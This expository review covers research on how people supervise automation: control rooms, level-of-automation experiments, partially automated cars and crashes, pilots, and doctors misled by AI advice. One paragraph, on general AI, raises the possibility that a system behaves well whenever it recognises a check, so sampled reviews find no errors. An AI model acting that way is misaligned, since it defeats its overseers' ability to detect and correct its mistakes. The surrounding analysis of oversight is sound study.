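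Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After only monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn what those people knew.

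An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

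Bainbridge's most serious irony applies directly to supervising AI. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and does it faster, she cannot follow its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, she has no sound basis for that judgement either.

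She suggests some remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Engineers could make automatic systems fail in obvious ways, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Where operators must check individual decisions, the computer could work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

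### Endsley's experiments on awareness and recovery

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument but reports no new experiment. The engineer Mica Endsley tested part of that argument by measuring *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In her experiment, published in 1995, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, the people with poor awareness were also slow to make decisions on their own. Participants who had kept more control stayed more aware, probably because making a choice takes more active thought than reviewing one.

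An intermediate level of automation might give people the benefits of automation without the loss of awareness. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment on ten levels of automation. Its scale divides control into four functions, and each level assigns every function to the person, the computer or both.

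| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
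| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to decide which to deal with first.

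The students did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions to test the student's awareness.

Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made every decision and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer both generated options, possibly because this overloaded them. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference. The most boxes reached the centre under manual control, and the number fell at higher levels, so by this measure more automation was better.

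Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that automating the last function, carrying out the choice, helped people most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who no longer carried out the choices themselves recovered less well. People had higher awareness and less work when the computer selected the options, so awareness does not simply fall as automation rises. In this task, not having to choose may have left people more attention for the screen.

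The experiment was small for comparing ten levels. Each student had two failure trials, which gave about six per level, so a difference between two neighbouring levels could easily be due to chance.

### Combining 18 experiments

Some researchers expect automation to help until it fails, and a higher degree of automation (DOA) to do more damage when it does. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the idea and the evidence for it from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

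The original papers rarely reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated. They then ranked them by how well people performed, counting two conditions as tied unless their performance differed by a statistically significant amount. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares every pair of conditions.

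Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a modest aid and a powerful aid. People do significantly better with the powerful aid than in the other two conditions, which tie. Of the three pairs, two agree with the ranking by automation, none is reversed and one is tied. A standard version of the formula that allows for ties gives:

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / √(all pairs × untied pairs) = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

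A tau of 1 would mean that every step up in automation improved performance, and a tau of −1 that every step made it worse. For each outcome, the researchers averaged tau over the experiments that measured it.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
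| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is by far the most secure. Five of the nine experiments on failure found that people did worse after more automation. The average effect on awareness was barely statistically significant, and Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment was one of two that showed an effect in the opposite direction.

Rankings also discard a lot of information. An aid that slows recovery by one second gets the same score as an aid that makes recovery impossible, if both differences are significant. A tie can mean that automation had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Some pairs of systems also have no clear order, such as when one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the acting. The researchers reported that none of the 18 experiments posed this problem, but the ten levels in the 1999 experiment seem to. At level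 3 the computer carries out every action but generates no options, while at level 4 it does part of each task.

### The boundary between analysis and choosing an action

The researchers separately analyzed six experiments in which some aids only helped people understand a situation and others also chose or took the action. The trade-off was much steeper here, with a tau of +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. Their explanation is that people keep their understanding of the situation up to date when they choose for themselves.

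This matters for a cap on autonomy because most approval rules let the AI choose the action. An agent that proposes a payment and waits for approval has already gathered the information, analysed it and selected an action. If the boundary is real, the agent's supervisor is on the more dangerous side of it, even though every payment needs her approval.

However, the figure of −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, both from the same group in Berlin. These were the only two that measured how people worked by hand after a failure, and their scores were −0.82 and −1. In the first, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, a student had to identify the fault, order the right repair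 and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

Some students had no help. The others had one of three aids:

- one that diagnosed the fault
- one that diagnosed it and listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out
- one that did everything itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan

Automation improved performance and reduced workload. When the aid later stopped working, only the students who had used the most automated version had trouble returning to manual control. Those who had carried out a list of actions chosen by the machine did not. In this experiment, the trouble therefore began when people stopped *acting*, one stage later than the boundary in the meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's students also recovered worse when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. Under either boundary, an approval rule offers little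 protection, since the most automated aid in Berlin also required approval before acting.

An aid can also keep working but give a wrong answer, and then a recommendation alone may cause harm. As Manzey and colleagues recount, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong answers hurt performance more with the aid that recommended actions, which pilots followed even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, students were about as likely to trust a wrong diagnosis whichever aid they had.

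Manzey and colleagues examined these mistakes more closely in a second experiment. Some people accepted a wrong diagnosis without checking all the relevant readings. Others saw readings that contradicted it and discounted them, or looked at the readings without taking them in. Requiring supervisors to open the relevant file before approving would address only the first error. Experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers did, which suggests that supervisors should see an aid fail during training.

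In one experiment, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. Contrary to the expected pattern, people recovered better after using the more automated aid, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. The result is hard to interpret because the two groups worked under different time pressure, but it suggests that how people use the time automation saves them can matter more than the level of automation.

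Leaving the final choice to people can also help them stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared a fully automated targeting system with one that found and identified the target but left weapon release to the pilot. Pilots with the partly automated system responded faster on a monitoring task. They also tracked more accurately than pilots who did everything by hand.

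### Whether professionals show the same trade-off

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear power plants, doubt that the results apply to professionals. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes their growing disillusionment with such models and lists their simulator studies since 1997.

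Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* responds to another researcher's defence of automation levels. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel planning drone routes, and had no significant effect in the other two experiments. They also question whether the ranking method can support any conclusion about performance, workload or awareness.

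Their objection is a good reason not to apply the average to a power plant, but it is weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect professionals. Only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, had measured how well people worked by hand after the automation failed. Before 2014, hardly anyone had tested this more worrying half of the prediction on experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, guided by software that had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. More automation *raised* the crews' awareness, and there was no sign of the expected damage to performance when something failed.

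Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons to doubt that this was a fair test:

- The failures were in the plant, for instance a valve that did not close, while the software that helped the crews kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, which a crew could know without knowing what the readings currently were.
- Crews themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.
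- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference after failures.
- Nobody had measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is the most damaging to the claim that the effect is absent. An aid for dealing with faults should help people while it works, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when it fails. The crews' reports also deserve some weight, because an experienced operator may notice a growing problem before it affects her results. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical.

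The dispute then turned to what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined failure too narrowly or too broadly, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. An automatic system that works exactly as its designers intended can still cause an accident if a sensor gives it false readings. In a typical experiment, the automation stops or makes an unexplained mistake at random, so participants cannot learn when to distrust it, whereas experienced operators often do learn this.

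The usual experimental design may also overstate how well people would perform at work. Participants often face several failures in one session, and people who miss the first are more likely to catch the next. For a supervisor whose system has worked for a year, any failure is something like a first failure. NASA-hosted slides on the lumberjack effect recommend transparency as a remedy, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. Several reviews published since 2020 found that transparency can improve awareness and help people recover from failures.

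Some intended users of automation levels have abandoned them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite several airlines that wrote policies around a fixed ladder of levels and later dropped it, because pilots switch on features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle separately, in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker whose technical group had been reviewing two of the scales asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. A regulator who wanted to cap AI agents at a certain level would have the same difficulty as the airlines, since within a single task one agent may search freely, draft with advice and spend money only with approval.

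### Adaptive automation

A fixed level of automation may be the wrong aim if people need help when they are busy and practice when they are not. *Adaptive automation* raises the machine's share of the work when demands are high and lowers it when they fall. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a period in each shift, which has a similar purpose but follows a set schedule.

In one test, 60 undergraduates operated a simulated military ground vehicle. They had to drive it along a route, look for enemies in a video feed and report changes on a map. The map task alternated between easy and hard periods. About half the students had an aid that played a sound whenever the map changed, and the others had an aid that drove the vehicle. Each student tried their aid both always on and on only during the hard periods.

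The sound improved performance more than the driving aid did because watching the screen was the main burden. Switching the sound on only when it was needed reduced workload, but doing the same with the driving aid increased it. Intermittent automation can therefore add to a person's work if it helps with a task that isn't the main burden.

Jamieson and Skraaning also warn that if the best level depends on the situation and the operator's state of mind, researchers may end up describing case after case without finding a general rule that designers could use. For AI agents, somebody would also have to decide when to change the level. An agent that made this decision would be setting its own autonomy, while a supervisor would have to recognise a dangerous moment before it arrived.

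### From control rooms to general AI

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents, and much of it carries over. An accountant who only approves payments will lose practice at tracing a suspicious invoice, just as a plant operator loses practice at keeping the process steady. If her firm bought the system because it spots fraud better than she does, she also faces the impossible task of checking its decisions.

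The time pressure in these experiments carries over less well to AI. Operators usually had seconds or minutes to act and could not simply pause a plant or an aircraft. A manager who doubts a contract drafted by AI can put it aside until tomorrow. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for much office work. The laboratory results on fast recovery apply better to agents that trade shares or defend a network than to agents that do this kind of office work.

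The experiments also relied on participants being able to take over. The tasks were narrow, and participants had learned to do them by hand, often within a few hours. Someone who asks a general system to write software in a language she has never learned has no manual skill to fall back on. The measured difficulty of returning to manual work may therefore understate the problem for general AI, since many of its users could not do the work at all.

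In an air-defence simulation, participants identified approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile, with anything from no automation to full automation. When the workload was low and participants had information missing from the computer's model, every arrangement that included a person did better than the computer alone. A supervisor would have fewer such advantages over a general AI system with access to a firm's files and messages, though she might still know what a client had said in person.

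All of these experiments, even the most pessimistic, tested how people handled faulty machines, none of which acted to avoid detection. If a system's errors do not depend on whether anyone is checking, a supervisor can estimate the error rate from a random sample. But if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a check, the sample could contain no errors while the unchecked work contained many.

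Finally, the licensed crews whose awareness rose with automation had trained for one plant and understood its equipment. Most people who supervise general AI have no comparable training, and the system's abilities change with every new version. In this respect they are closer to the students, for whom the evidence of a trade-off is strongest. To keep these supervisors able to take over, a firm could let the AI gather and analyse information but leave decisions and actions to them. The firm would then lose much of the improvement in routine work that automation brings.

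## Supervising partly automated cars and aircraft

An autonomy cap depends on people supervising machines. Cars that steer and brake by themselves while a driver watches are the largest test of this so far. One US investigation of Tesla's system covers 3.2 million vehicles. Unlike the crews in a power-plant simulator, most of these drivers have had no special training in supervising a machine.

### Who is responsible at each level

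Engineers sort driving automation into six levels. At level 0, the car gives only warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking. At level 1 it either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both. A level 3 car does all the driving but may prompt the driver to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", although the car steers and brakes. The driver remains responsible because the car may miss a hazard without detecting its mistake. Level 2 works by an intervention rule, since SAE (2022), the engineering society that defines the levels, tells drivers to supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it.

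At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. She then has to handle the situations the car cannot, though she may have been reading a moment earlier. In rare cases the car may give no signal. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a guide from the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a mechanical failure.

### Where drivers look

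In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies and found no overall difference in mental workload between manual driving and level 2 driving, in which the driver supervises the car. The studies had 1,482 participants, and about half of the studies took place on real roads. Vasta and Biondi expressed every difference in standard deviations, which let them average results from questionnaires, heart monitors and eye trackers.

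With the automation on, drivers looked more at the dashboard and other places off the road. The effect was medium-sized, about half a standard deviation, and did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads.

The results for side activities, such as texting, were less clear. These rose by 0.28 standard deviations overall, but most of the rise came from three groups of people in simulators. On real roads the increase was 0.11 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies with null results were never published. However, most of the road studies monitored drivers or restricted their phone use, so they may understate how much people do these things when alone.

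The workload measures also gave conflicting results. Drivers responded slightly more slowly to test signals when the automation was on. Slower responses usually mean the main task is taking more attention, but boredom can also cause them. Vasta and Biondi suspect that drivers find supervision dull and look around to stay alert. If so, a supervisor may be as busy as a driver but put less effort into watching the road.

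### What changes over a month

Most of those studies lasted no more than a few hours per driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have filmed people driving borrowed cars for a month.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. Volvo's software changed twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time in which a driver's eyes and hands were on something unrelated to driving, such as a phone or a sandwich.

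| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with the automation on than when driving by hand. Within a month, their distraction with it on had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

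The evidence for these increases is limited. Group A's increase was not statistically significant. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7 percent amounts to roughly nine minutes, mostly spent on eating, grooming and similar activities. Group C's figures are based on about 26 hours of use. Its drivers had the newest software, drove the most and had training that emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated in this study.

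IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier analysis of group A, in which drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. But they did so only about 6 percent of the time, and group B almost never did.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system that checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, the car flashed a message and then added sounds. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

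Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that stopped at the flashing message rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks, but by the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner. They had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the reminders escalated.

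The reminders were also a poor measure of attention. In about half the cases that analysts could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers usually cleared the reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee. Because it appeared on the central screen, they looked at the road less while it was showing, 56 percent of the time compared with 77 percent just before.

Lockouts may have worked better, since nine of the 16 came in the first week and only one in the last, but one driver accounted for 12 of them. The researchers also coded behaviour only around each reminder, so their results don't show how attentive drivers were for the rest of a trip.

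IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will just nudge the wheel. A firm that judges its staff's oversight of an AI agent by counting their approvals could expect a similar result.

Drivers' expectations also vary by product, even among systems that all require the driver to pay attention. In a survey reported in Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53 percent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

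### A crash in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets people take their hands off the wheel on approved roads if they keep watching ahead. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the minutes before the crash largely from the Ford's records.

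| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 25 minutes | The driver starts the car |
| Between about 15 and 5 minutes | The car twice tells him to hold the wheel as it leaves hands-free mode, and he does so within two seconds each time |
| Moments | The car in front swerves into the next lane to avoid the Honda |
| Last 5 seconds | He looks mainly at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and glances at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total |
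| 2 seconds | A camera photographs him facing forward, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither he nor the car has braked or steered away |

At that speed, the car covered about 170 metres in the last five seconds. Its driver monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. It issued alerts only when a driver looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96 percent of the time without triggering an alert.

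The car was also badly equipped to avoid a stopped car. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignored any vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving, because Ford worried that signs and bridges would trigger sudden braking. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence in those conditions. The owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limitation, so the driver had little reason to know that he was the main protection against a stopped car.

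The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to his relying too much on the automation. The car's failure to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. The Honda's driver was drunk and may have stopped in the lane because of it. A single crash can't show how often supervision fails, and people also hit stationary cars when driving without automation. But this crash shows that a second layer of supervision can fail at the same moment as the first. The monitor was meant to catch an inattentive driver, but its rule for measuring attention didn't flag the way he was looking.

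### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, a drunk driver using BlueCruise in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing the drivers of both. The monitor in her car could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in front of it.

In March 2026, after investigating both crashes, the NTSB called for federal performance standards for driver monitors. It asked Ford to build monitors that add up short distractions over a longer period. It also wanted carmakers to record more data on partial automation, since Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB can only recommend these changes.

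NHTSA, which can order recalls, escalated an inquiry into 3.2 million Teslas, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). The inquiry began with crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In 2025, the agency opened another investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas using the feature reportedly broke traffic laws. Tesla now calls the feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

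Automation is not always at fault in these crashes, because a driver who can intervene to prevent an accident can also cause one. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at highway speed and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

### Google's decision to remove the supervisor

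The regulators' remedy is to watch drivers more closely. Google had already tried something similar and abandoned it. In 2012, it let employees from outside its self-driving project use its cars on the highway part of their commute. The employees promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew cameras were filming them. The project's monthly report for October 2015 describes one volunteer who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

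The team concluded that people quickly trust a system they have seen work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It decided to build cars that never need a person to take over, and the project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The team's conclusion comes from a company's account of a small trial, not a controlled experiment, but the later IIHS results fit it well.

Google thus dealt with unreliable supervision by giving the car more autonomy rather than capping it. It could do so because driving is a narrow task, so engineers can map a city, restrict the cars to it and test them there for millions of miles. Developers can't do the same for a general-purpose agent because they can't list everything that someone might ask of it.

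### Why airline pilots do better

Airline pilots are the best evidence that people can supervise automation well. The autopilot flies most of a typical flight, and pilots have supervised it for decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, collision warnings and air traffic control also made flying safer, so this record does not measure how much the pilots' supervision contributed.

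Even pilots lose some skills when they rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

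Manual skill can also fade. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often.

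These losses matter most when the automation hands back control without warning. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly and the crew had several minutes to save it, but they raised the nose until the wings lost lift and did not recognise what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

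### Which of these supports a user of general AI would have

Training and experience requirements set by airlines and regulators help pilots supervise automation successfully. In the United States, a pilot usually needs 1,500 hours of flying before an airline can hire her. She then trains on a particular type of aircraft and returns regularly to a simulator, where instructors simulate engine and instrument failures. In contrast, people can start using general AI with no training. A firm could copy part of the airlines' method by planting errors in an AI agent's work and checking whether staff catch them.

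A pilot's working conditions also help her stay attentive. Her job during the flight is to fly and monitor the aircraft, and the rules require a second pilot beside her. Below 10,000 feet, US rules forbid the crew any activity that is not needed for safety. The pilots also work from checklists and call out readings that look wrong. By contrast, people who delegate a task to an AI agent usually do so to free themselves for other work, which draws their attention away from supervising the agent.

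Pilots also benefit from knowing what a correct flight looks like. The route, height and speed are set in advance, and the instruments show any departure from them. An accountant checking payments against a list of invoices has a similar standard, but a manager who asks an agent for a business strategy does not.

Aircraft also change slowly, and regulators approve important changes before airlines use them. An AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and its customers may learn about the new model's weaknesses only by using it. Pilots can also report their mistakes confidentially to a programme that NASA has run since 1976, so other crews can learn from a near miss, but users of AI have no equally established system.

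Unlike a pilot or a driver, a user of AI can often pause her work, but she still has to notice that something is wrong. That takes specialised training, which is the hardest part of pilots' support to reproduce for AI users. Pilots qualify on one type of aircraft at a time, whereas the same AI system may draft a contract and change a company's software, and each job needs a supervisor who knows that field. Supervisors therefore need more training each time developers extend a system to a new field.

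## How well people check what general-purpose AI tells them and does

Someone who asks a chat assistant about a rash, a lease and a spreadsheet lacks a pilot's training, but her position is easier in other ways, because nothing happens until she decides and she can take as long as she likes. If people fail to control AI even under these conditions, a strict cap on autonomy will not give them control.

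Much of the evidence comes from studies of doctors. The test cases have known answers, so experimenters can plant a mistake in the AI's advice and see who catches it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Half received the model's real recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 percent for the first group and 73.3 percent for the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

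The second group had sound advice on half its cases, so if the whole loss came from the other half, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. They did not have to use the advice, but about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Three serious errors in six cases is also an unusually high rate, and a doctor who kept finding errors that often would probably stop trusting the tool.

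An earlier experiment on mammograms suggests how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
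|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Showing sources might help people decide when to believe an AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, giving 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

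In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have concerned harder questions. Still, these physicians read the sources, as careful users are supposed to do, and often gave up a correct answer anyway.

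*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. People who open a chat assistant because they don't know the answer usually see the AI's answer first too.

Some doctors are much better at resisting bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists used an AI system that analyzes lung tissue. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and by the researchers' strict definition, its error misled a pathologist in only 12 of those. The pathologists could check the system's findings against the tissue itself. The system was also a narrow tool, used by people trained for the same narrow job.

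A field trial of a general chatbot was also reassuring, though less directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help and found no systematic difference, so doctors did not seem to be copying its assessments. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught an error by the chatbot.

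### Less effort with better AI

People may check less as AI improves because a check is less likely to find an error. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, built a simple model of this. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 to a recruiter, and a proper check, which always reveals the right answer, takes effort she values at $1. If the AI is 80 percent likely to be right, checking gains her $2 on average, so she checks and is always right. If the AI is 95 percent likely to be right, checking gains her only 50 cents, so she follows the AI without checking and makes the right decision 95 percent of the time, less often than with the weaker AI.

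Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the model on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

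Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent the most time of any group, including those with no AI. They also made slightly better decisions than recruiters with the 85 percent AI, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence in it.

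The economic blogger Jason Collins used the published regressions to work out how often recruiters were right. By his reading, it was 72.3 percent of the time with no AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. In *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), he doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference between the two AIs. The instructions also described the AIs differently, for example as making "a few" or "some" mistakes, and recruiters may have reacted to the wording. He trusts the results on time and effort more.

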